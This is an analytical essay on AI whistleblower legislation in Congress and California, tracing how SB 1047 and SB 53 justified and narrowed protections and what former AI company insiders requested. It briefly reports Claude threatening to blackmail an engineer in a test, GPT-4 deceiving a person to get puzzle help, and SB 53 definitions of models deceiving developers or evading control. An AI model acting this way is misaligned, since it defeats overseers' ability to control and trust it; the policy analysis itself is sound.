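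The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which he does not chair. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page updated in June 2026, still listed that referral as the latest action more than a year later, so the committee had not voted on the bill. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Republican and a Democrat from California, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

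Obernolte then included whistleblower protection in a much broader proposal that he released with Trahan in June 2026. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", the same heading that Grassley's bill uses. Trahan had also worked on the issue before, when she and Warren pressed OpenAI about its contracts two years earlier.

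The whistleblower section is part of a larger draft bill that would also override state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A member of Congress could therefore support the whistleblower section but vote against the bill. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a separate bill on audits and transparency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

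Grassley kept trying to pass his own bill, and in late September 2026 he sought unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill remained pending afterwards. If Congress does not enact it before the session ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

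## The reasons California lawmakers gave

California lawmakers explained their whistleblower provisions differently in 2024 and 2025. About a month before the Senate hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who helped strengthen the provisions in SB 1047, said punitive agreements had left people in the AI industry feeling muzzled. She was using the burden on workers as evidence of a problem. When lawmakers took up SB 53 the following year, they and their staff argued mainly that employees can see dangers that outsiders cannot.

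### How SB 1047's protections grew

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. In June, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, recommended expanding the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. "Expanding" implies that the bill already protected employees to some extent, so the events of May and June can explain why the protections grew, but perhaps not why Wiener included any in the first place.

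Shortly before the committee acted, Vox had reported on OpenAI's exit contracts, OpenAI had disbanded an internal safety group, and current and former employees had published the Right to Warn letter. Its signers had objected to laws that cover only illegal activity. The expanded bill addressed that objection by letting employees tell the state about a model that could cause critical harm.

Bauer-Kahan told the reporter that she had helped add the protections because insiders said punitive non-disclosure agreements had muzzled them, even as more of them spoke out. "Muzzled" is the reporter's paraphrase and may not be her own word. Her account confirms part of the connection, whereas the order of events alone would not show that the letter or the contracts influenced anyone.

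Her explanation is the clearest case in either bill's history of a lawmaker using a sacrifice as evidence of a problem. She named no one who had signed or refused an agreement, and mentioned no sum of money. Her reason was that the agreements existed and kept people quiet. A legislator could have accepted that reason even while thinking all of these insiders were wrong about AI.

Bauer-Kahan gave two more reasons in a written statement. She said Californians would be comfortable with new technologies only if employees could "report dangerous practices without fear of retaliation". She also said the protections had to go beyond known risks, because advanced AI might cause harms that nobody could yet predict. A law that listed only known dangers would not protect an employee who discovered a new one, and the Right to Warn letter made a similar argument.

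California had already limited agreements of this kind through the Silenced No More Act, which since 2022 has let workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Ifeyoma Ozoma, a former technology company employee who had written a handbook for whistleblowers, co-sponsored the law. Legislators who had voted for it did not need a dramatic new case to persuade them that contracts can hide wrongdoing.

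The whistleblower provisions of SB 1047 also faced little resistance. The Markup reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill but said almost nothing about these provisions. Opponents concentrated on the testing and safety requirements, which they said would burden small companies and discourage developers from releasing models openly. Supporters therefore had little reason to call a brave witness to defend the whistleblower provisions.

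Wiener's own case for a binding law did not depend on insiders. The large companies had made voluntary safety commitments, but he told legislative hearings that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure for profit they would face. Toner, who could speak from experience, made a similar point to the US senators that September when she described how fragile OpenAI's internal safeguards were. Wiener's was a general argument about incentives that anyone could assess.

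### What Kokotajlo and other employees told California

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his wealth by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement, supported SB 1047 partly because of its whistleblower protections. As an example, he told the reporter that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the required approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. Toner later told the Senate subcommittee about the same incident but put the number of users in the tens of thousands.

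Kokotajlo said of whistleblowers that "sometimes the people who are worried will turn out to be wrong", and sometimes they would be right. He and the other signatories of the Right to Warn letter wanted employees to be able to take concerns anonymously to independent organisations with the expertise to check them. How much an employee had given up to speak would matter much less under such a system.

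In late August 2024, after OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote a joint letter supporting the bill. They began by explaining that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and had resigned after losing trust in the company. This opening drew on both their sacrifice and what they had seen, and gave readers a reason to take them seriously.

The rest of their argument depended less on readers trusting them, because Altman's statements, OpenAI's position and Congress's record on AI were all public. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation, yet his company was opposing an actual bill. They also rejected OpenAI's view that the matter belonged to Congress, because they did not expect Congress to act. OpenAI replied that the two men had mischaracterised its position.

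More than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI followed in September with a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. Accounts differ on the exact number. Writing in a personal capacity, they argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could reasonably test for these dangers and guard against them.

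The signatories relied on their expertise and their numbers, and did not claim to have made sacrifices. Signing was probably riskier for some than for others. OpenAI, Google and Meta had criticised the bill, so current employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, had endorsed it, and Anthropic had said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A current OpenAI employee's signature was therefore stronger evidence of conviction than an xAI employee's, although the letter presented them all alike.

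Neither letter had much chance of changing the whistleblower provisions. The legislature passed SB 1047 within days of the first letter, and by the time of the second, Newsom could only sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature. Wiener was already on the employees' side, so even a warm reply from him would be little evidence of their influence. A year later, he summarised the bill and its veto for an Assembly committee without mentioning either letter.

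### Newsom's veto

Newsom was the only person the employees still had to persuade, and he vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

The Assembly's privacy committee later reprinted a long extract from Newsom's veto message. In the extract, he does not mention whistleblowers, employees or either letter. The whistleblower provisions failed only because they were part of a bill he rejected for other reasons.

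He did specify the evidence he wanted, saying he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also praised the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies. His demand for analysis may have been an indirect response to the employees, whose second letter made forecasts without supplying data, but it could equally have been a response to the bill's academic supporters, or to neither group.

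Sacrifice and inside knowledge did not prevent the veto. Kokotajlo had taken one of the largest known financial risks of any AI critic, and more than a hundred insiders had given their professional opinion. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but they disagreed about which models to regulate, a question that a witness's courage could not settle.

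### The case for SB 53 in April 2025

When Wiener tried again, he began with a much smaller bill, SB 53. In the spring of 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing service for researchers and startups. Before a committee votes on a bill, California's legislative staff write an analysis of its purpose and the arguments for and against it. Staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee, which is separate from the US Senate's, made the fullest case for the whistleblower section in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), their analysis for a hearing on 8 April.

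Their argument has four steps:

1. AI companies understand their own models far better than regulators or the public do.
2. Most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without information from insiders.
3. Employees can recognise serious risks that people outside the company would miss.
4. If those employees cannot speak safely, companies may release dangerous systems before anyone else knows about the danger.

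Staff based this argument on insiders' access. They called whistleblowers "the last line of defense" when a company puts profit or growth ahead of public welfare, but did not mention what any whistleblower had lost. Their reasoning would apply equally to an employee who reported a danger and suffered no harm.

The second step raises a problem that the staff did not discuss. If officials cannot judge a model without inside help, they may also struggle to judge an employee's warning about it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the California Department of Justice expected to need eight more staff for its duties under the later, larger version of the bill. The department planned to hire lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and to pay outside consultants. The consultants might supply the missing expertise, and officials would at least know where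 to look after an insider's warning.

The bill's three sponsors are advocacy groups called Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsor is an organisation that promotes it and often helps to draft it. In a letter quoted in the April analysis, the sponsors and their allies agreed that AI researchers would probably be the first to know about a danger, but they also described what stops such people from speaking:

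- **Contracts.** Companies commonly use broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which may prevent an employee from taking a safety concern even to the government.
- **Fear.** Employees may not tell their managers about a concern because they might be dismissed or punished.
- **Gaps in the law.** In older industries, a serious hazard will often break some rule, so the law protects the person who reports it. AI has far fewer rules to break.

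The sponsors were using sacrifices as evidence of a problem, as Bauer-Kahan had the year before. They mentioned OpenAI only as one of several companies that already had an internal reporting process, to show that the bill would not require anything unusual. They did not name it as a company that had silenced people. Blumenthal had praised Toner for making their third point in Washington.

A change to the bill's wording suggests that the complaint about contracts had some effect. The late March version barred companies from using a "rule, regulation, or policy" to stop employees reporting serious risks. By July, drafters had added "contract", along with a ban on contracts that block reports already protected by California law. These additions match the sponsors' April complaint. They are better evidence of influence than a compliment would be, but nobody recorded who asked for them, and a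 court might have treated a standard contract as a policy anyway.

At this stage, the committee had received no timely letters opposing SB 53, and the state Senate passed it on 28 May by 37 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on regulating the most advanced models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li, a former Google scientist, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

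The group published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the report's passage on whistleblowers. The group found that existing laws usually protect people only if their report is on a suitable subject and follows the correct procedure. Citing earlier research on several jurisdictions, it said that many of these laws focus on reports of lawbreaking.

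The experts' example of what this leaves out was a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which could be clearly risky and still break no law. They suggested that policymakers consider protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

Their example closely resembles the incident in India that Kokotajlo and Toner had described. The experts may have had that incident in mind, but the quoted passage mentions no company or person. Anyone who knew that AI companies write their own safety policies would also think of this example first.

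Wiener expanded SB 53 in July to put more of the group's recommendations into law, including by requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025) promoted the amendments as a way to write the experts' advice into law. From then on, supporters also used the report to justify the whistleblower section. In a later letter, the sponsors said the bill "mirrored" the report's recommendation.

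The idea of protecting whistleblowers cannot have come from the report, because SB 1047 included such protections before the working group existed, and SB 53 included them before the group finished its report. In Carol Weiss's terms, this was political use of research, because supporters used the report to defend a position they already held. The report's endorsement was still valuable, particularly because the governor had asked for expert advice and the group's co-leader had opposed SB 1047.

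The July analysis also contains proposed findings, the statements of fact and purpose that the legislature puts at the start of a law. One says that companies that study the effects of their own technology can come to know much more than the public. Another calls whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency". The proposed findings don't mention contracts, retaliation or employees' losses. By July, supporters were presenting whistleblowers mainly as a source of information.

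### Objections from business groups

The provisions met organised opposition only after the bill had been expanded. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said that SB 53 would rewrite whistleblower law for a single industry without good reason. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second staff analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, quotes their letter.

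Existing law ties whistleblower protection to illegal conduct. The bill's supporters saw this as the law's flaw, but the groups defended it. They said a worker can tell fairly easily whether something is illegal, while researchers working on new technology may sincerely disagree about what is dangerous. They considered the bill's standard, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, too subjective to apply consistently.

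This is a reasonable concern, because an employee can sincerely fear a danger and be wrong about it. But the groups' claim that existing law already covered AI safety was less convincing. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that mainly protects people who report fraud and breaches of securities rules. An employee who found a dangerous model would need to show some connection to investors, which is the guesswork Toner had described to the senators.

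Lawmakers kept the whistleblower section but narrowed it. Staff listed the removal of contractors from the protections among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, the section would no longer protect outside specialists hired to test a company's models, even though they may be among the first to find a fault. The two sides disagreed over which reports and which people to protect, and neither appealed to anyone's sacrifice.

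### Wiener and Bauer-Kahan in September 2025

When Wiener and Bauer-Kahan discussed the protections at the hearing on 11 September, both spoke about future whistleblowers rather than past ones. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener said that someone at an AI company who sees a danger to the public should be able to "say something without fearing retribution from their employer". He cited the risk of punishment as a reason for the law but gave no example of an employer who had punished anyone.

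Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law. Bauer-Kahan replied that such people would not identify themselves, so the state needed another way to learn about risks. She said whistleblower protection would help because many company employees were "good actors who want to keep our communities safe".

The previous summer, she had talked about agreements that silence people. Now she praised employees' motives and described employees as a source of warnings. The two reasons are compatible, since a state that wants information from insiders has to remove whatever stops them from giving it. She was also answering a different question. She was praising employees as a group, most of whom had lost nothing by speaking, so she was not treating sacrifice as a credential.

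Bauer-Kahan added that the working group had supported the protections, and the committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

### What the public papers mention

The table covers Bauer-Kahan's comments in 2024, the reasons set out in four official analyses of SB 53, and the September hearing.

| Source | Senate hearing or its witnesses | Former AI company employees | Costs of speaking | Main reason for protection |
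|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer-Kahan, in The Markup, August 2024 | None; the hearing was a month away | None named | Punitive agreements | Insiders feel muzzled |
| Senate Judiciary Committee of California, April 2025 | None | Fei-Fei Li, on universities' lack of computing power | Gagging contracts and fear of dismissal, in the sponsors' letter | Insiders know what outsiders cannot |
| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025 | None | Kokotajlo, in a footnote on AGI forecasts | None | The working group's advice |
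| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, September 2025 | None | Kokotajlo, in the same footnote | None | The working group's advice |
| Office of Senate Floor Analyses, September 2025 | None | Li, as a leader of the working group | Employees who cannot safely speak up | Insiders' knowledge and the working group's advice |
| Hearing transcript from CalMatters, September 2025 | None | None named | Fear of retribution | Employees can warn the public |

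In the Assembly analyses, staff named Kokotajlo only when citing *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that he co-wrote, on how soon AGI might arrive. They did not mention that he had worked at OpenAI or refused its contract. Both analyses also include Li and Dario Amodei, but in their current roles. Amodei once worked at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic.

The September analysis mentions a loss of equity value in reference to an amendment, which made clear that such a loss would not count as property damage when the state decides whether a risk is catastrophic. The mention does not concern employees.

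The table does not include the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53. That committee was responsible for the whistleblower section and approved the bill 12–0 on 1 July 2025. The privacy committee's staff left the merits of the section to their Judiciary colleagues, who they said had analysed it thoroughly. If any official paper on the bill discusses OpenAI's exit contracts or the people who resisted them, it is probably the Judiciary analysis.

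### How much the silence proves

The other papers may omit the story of OpenAI's contracts only because everyone involved already knew it. Bauer-Kahan had cited muzzled insiders in 2024, and the following year her committee wrote two of the analyses in the table. Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The supporters of SB 53 included the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which Harris had advised.

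Committee staff may also have had good reasons to leave the cases out. Their job is to explain a bill and report the arguments about it, and naming a company would have started a dispute over what that company had done. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to employees' equity by then, so a general complaint about contracts was easier to defend.

On the other hand, the staff did use vivid examples. In the Assembly analyses, they described how Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer in a test, and how GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to get help with a puzzle. In April, Senate staff had quoted a long newspaper passage about universities' shortage of computer chips. The staff could have included a paragraph on an employee who risked almost $2 million to keep his right to speak, but they evidently did not think the argument for whistleblower protection needed one.

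The number of papers that omit the insiders' cases makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because staff reuse each other's text. The Senate floor analysis repeats whole paragraphs from April, and the two Assembly analyses share most of their wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors influenced by the cases would omit them 60 per cent of the time, and other authors 95 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, five independent omissions would reduce the chance of such influence to about 9 per cent. If the four analyses and the hearing amount to only three independent sources, the chance falls only to about 20 per cent.

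Lawmakers' silence about the sacrifices is also stronger evidence against some uses of them than others. A drafter can read about OpenAI's contract and add the word "contract" to a bill without saying where the idea came from. The sacrifice has then served as evidence of a problem, but the clause is the only trace of it. But a lawmaker who wants colleagues to believe a witness because of what the witness gave up has to tell them about the sacrifice. Wiener and Bauer-Kahan had an obvious opportunity to do this on 11 September, when Dixon was asking sceptical questions, and neither did.

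## What the California provisions protect, compared with what insiders asked for

California's SB 53 protects safety staff at AI companies who warn the state about a catastrophic danger, even if their company has broken no law. Saunders and Toner had asked the US senators for this kind of protection. But the law does not protect anyone who goes to the press, and it does not mention the threat to vested equity that made OpenAI's exit contract notorious.

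### What the insiders wanted

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter addressed AI companies, not legislators. They asked each company to commit to four principles, which Saunders attached to his testimony:

1. **No ban on criticism.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or retaliate by interfering with a critic's vested economic benefits.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, through a process whose anonymity they can verify.
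3. **Open criticism.** They can also raise concerns with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. **A last resort.** The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that employees should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go to the public. A law that created an adequate anonymous process would therefore weaken the signatories' own case for public disclosure.

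The hearing witnesses had made more modest requests: contacts in government, protection for reports of serious but legal risks, and better advice for employees.

### The requests and the three texts

The table compares these requests with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it in August 2024, an early draft of SB 53, and SB 53 as signed. The draft is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), dated 27 March 2025. The signed text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

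| | Insiders' requests | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Current and former employees | Employees and officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | The same groups | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Serious risks, legal or not | Breaches of the bill's safety rules; unreasonable risk of critical harm | Critical risks; misleading statements about managing them | Dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of the law's transparency rules |
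| To whom | Board, regulators, an independent expert body | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, colleagues able to investigate | Attorney General, a federal authority, managers, covered colleagues able to investigate |
| Anonymous internal channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at large developers |
| Silencing contracts | No ban on criticism about risk | Employment terms could not block reports to the state | Rules and policies could not block reports; contracts not named | Contracts cannot block protected reports |
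| Vested equity | No retaliation through it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure to the public | Yes, within limits | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Remedies and burden of proof | Not specified | Temporary court orders; no burden-of-proof rule of its own | Court orders and legal fees; employer must justify the punishment | The same |

The version of SB 53 signed in September 2025 covers fewer people than the March draft but, in most respects, more kinds of report. Under the draft, a risk had to threaten more than 100 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The signed law lowers the threshold for deaths and injuries to more than 50 people. It also lets covered employees report any breach of the new transparency rules, whereas the draft covered only misleading statements about critical risks.

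Reporting is harder under the signed law than under the March draft, in which a risk of $1 billion in damage was enough by itself for a warning to qualify. The law requires that the company's activities pose a danger "to the public health or safety", so a warning about a purely financial disaster may not qualify, even though the definition of catastrophic risk includes such disasters.

### How the signed law works

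An employee who wants the new protection has to meet four conditions:

1. **The employer is a frontier developer.** It has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.
2. **The employee has a safety role.** The law protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
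3. **The subject qualifies.** The employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.
4. **The report goes to an approved recipient.** This can be the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

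A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's AI model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

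The definition excludes information that people can readily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

*Critical safety incidents* help to define who has a safety role. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), causing death, injury or property loss.
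- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. As under Grassley's bill, once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to justify that punishment by clear and convincing evidence. Meanwhile, a judge can issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider whether its conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the court can award her legal fees.

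The law's section on retaliation does not mention lost pay or compensation. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, predicted lawsuits over what an employee could recover, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig told employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) that employees could pursue damages. The law preserves remedies available under other laws, so an employee may still be able to get compensation, but her lawyer would have to identify another law that provides it. The civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to large developers that break the transparency rules, not to companies that retaliate.

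Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere employee with poor evidence could therefore use the channel and still lack protection if managers worked out who she was.

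All frontier developers must tell covered employees, including new recruits, about their rights. This partly meets Mitchell's request for companies to explain whistleblowing, but the law does not create an agency that employees can call with a hypothetical question.

### Protection for other employees

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects employees who report lawbreaking, whatever their job. SB 53 preserves that protection and adds to the violations employees can report, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer releases a model in breach of its framework, section 1102.5 protects even an engineer with no safety role who reports it.

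Governor Newsom's working group had used a very similar case as its example of risky conduct that might not break any law. SB 53 makes some of that conduct illegal, which addresses part of the problem Toner described. But a company can limit the effect by writing a vague framework, because employees cannot report it for breaking commitments it did not make.

### A researcher who reports weak security

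Suppose a researcher in Saunders's old position discovers that hundreds of colleagues could steal the company's most advanced model. He probably has a safety role because he studies how to control AI systems, and the law's list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control and deception by a model. Security is not his job, but the law does not limit covered employees to reporting on their own work. An engineer who found the same flaw while maintaining servers might not be covered.

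The researcher could report the flaw as a danger from a catastrophic risk, because the definition includes how a company stores its models. He would need reasonable cause to think that someone might steal the model and that it could then contribute to a disaster of the required kind. This would be plausible for a model that could give expert help with biological weapons, but much harder to argue about GPT-4, the model Saunders named.

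He could more easily report a breach of the transparency rules. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased model weights from theft by "internal or external parties". If the company had promised access controls and failed to apply them, the researcher could report the failure, and so could the server engineer under section 1102.5. The mention of internal parties fits Saunders's complaint, but theft by insiders is a standard concern in computer security, so the drafters could have included it without hearing his complaint.

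Protection also depends on who receives the report. The researcher could safely tell California's Attorney General, but it is less clear whether he could safely tell a US Senate subcommittee. Luskin notes that the law does not specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. She also finds it unclear which Attorney General the law refers to. This matters less, because the law directs employees to a hotline run by California's Attorney General, and the US Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority.

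SB 53 also might not have protected Saunders, because he testified seven months after he resigned. It defines a covered employee as "an employee" and does not mention former ones. A court might still protect someone whom a company punished after she left, but the federal bill explicitly covers former employees.

### A board member who raises concerns

SB 53 would almost certainly not have protected Toner, because she was an outside director and such directors are not normally employees. It also does not release directors from their confidentiality duties, which limited what she could tell the senators.

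The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported in December 2025 that early drafts covered board members. The March text does not name them. It lists corporate officers and unpaid advisers involved in managing risk, so a director in Toner's position would have had to argue that she was one of those advisers.

SB 53 does more to inform directors than to protect them. Under its quarterly rule, a board would see employees' anonymous warnings and the company's responses without relying on the chief executive to pass them on. This might have helped Toner, who said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety. But OpenAI's nonprofit board sat above the business that developed its models. If only the business counted as the developer, the rule might not have required anyone to send the reports to the nonprofit board.

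### A departing employee with equity at stake

Now suppose that a company offers a departing safety researcher an agreement like OpenAI's old one, with the same threat to her vested equity.

SB 53 bars the company from making or enforcing a contract that prevents her from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General. A promise never to criticise the company, with no exceptions, could prevent such a report. But the company could probably fix this by adding a sentence that allowed reports to the authorities. SB 53 would not then stop the company from forbidding her to criticise it in a newspaper.

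What happens to her equity depends on why the company takes it:

- **She reports a danger to the state, and the company cancels her equity in response.** This looks like retaliation, though she may have to establish that the law still covers her after she leaves.
- **She refuses to sign because she wants to speak to journalists.** SB 53 does not help her, because it protects neither the refusal nor the interview.
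- **She refuses to sign because the agreement has no exception for official reports.** She could argue that the company was trying to impose an illegal contract. The law does not directly settle whether that would save her equity.

A departing sales manager would have less protection because the new ban on contracts applies only to covered employees. She would have to rely on older laws, including section 1102.5.

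The only mention of equity in SB 53 is a provision that a fall in its value does not count as property damage. The Public Press described this as a limit on what a whistleblower could recover in court, but the more natural reading is that it limits which risks count as catastrophic.

### Criticism of the narrow coverage

Groups that had backed early versions of SB 53 were disappointed by the final one. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower coverage threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said supporters had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections.

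The main objection is persuasive because an employee's job title is a poor guide to what she might discover, as the server engineer's case shows. Many of the engineers who Saunders said could have stolen GPT-4 presumably had no responsibility for catastrophic risks. The law also leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press, and section 1102.5 protects employees rather than contractors.

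The law protects qualifying employees who report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Its list of critical safety incidents helps decide whose job qualifies, and someone who assesses the risk of such incidents qualifies before any occur. The Public Press confused two parts of the law when it reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe and reports of lawbreaking, employees are protected only after a safety problem has caused harm. Wiener sounded unsure when the Public Press asked him whether the law protected reports made before harm occurred, but the text supports his answer: "I think it would be before or after."

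Rosenberg also said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe, which is much less than proof. Still, an employee must decide whether to speak before any court has interpreted the law, and a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could discourage her even if she would eventually win.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had objected to the thresholds in the March draft for a similar reason. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the group pointed out that a danger might at first "just look odd", leaving a researcher unable to estimate its size. It also objected to the draft's list of ways a disaster could happen. If a model caused enormous damage by mismanaging an electricity grid, the disaster might fit none of the categories. The signed law has a similar list, so this objection still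 applies.

Luskin criticised the exclusion of lawful federal activity, noting that American nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health. The exclusion became more important as AI companies took on military work. In July 2025, the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### Why lawmakers narrowed the law

Most of the narrowing happened between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the Public Press. According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the amended bill on 12 September and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Legislators therefore had about a week to consider the changes.

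Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the fullest explanation. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He said that if the law protected too many people, many more might use it unfairly. Encode wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

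An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could misuse the protections by filing a weak safety report. The company would then have to meet a demanding standard of proof to defend the dismissal. Covering more people increases this risk.

The argument about trade secrets is weaker. Protected reports go to officials or to people inside the company, and California's public records law does not apply to the reports officials receive. Safety staff, whom the law protects, may also know more company secrets than many of the people it leaves out. In its comments on the March draft, AIWI had estimated that only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, people were in a position to make relevant reports.

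Wiener defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protected such reports, and also covered contractors. SB 53 still gives AI safety staff in California more protection than they had before, but lawmakers could have modelled it on broader laws.

Nobody has fully explained who asked for each cut. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. His staff acknowledged that he held talks with TechNet, an industry group, and that Anthropic provided "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee released letters from supporters and opponents but no direct correspondence with Wiener or his staff.

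### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but there are no public official figures yet on how employees have used it. The Attorney General's first annual report on their disclosures is due in January 2027. Before then, the office may share individual reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it does not have to publish them.

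Even the annual report will be incomplete, because its anonymised totals will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed and will leave out concerns that employees raise only through a company's internal channel. A low total would be as hard to interpret as the count of employees' requests that Grassley sought from OpenAI. Lawsuits over retaliation would normally be more visible, but Luskin notes that SB 53 still permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

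Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law. The next month, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations, according to the Public Press. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal law can override SB 53, and the House draft of June 2026 might do so if passed.

New York's governor signed a similar safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. For whistleblower protection, it relies on existing state law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Public Press presented the RAISE Act as the stronger law overall.

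### Why a resemblance does not prove influence

SB 53 resembles what the hearing witnesses asked for, but SB 1047 had already protected people who reported dangers even when no law was broken. Wiener could have taken that idea from his earlier bill without reading the Senate testimony.

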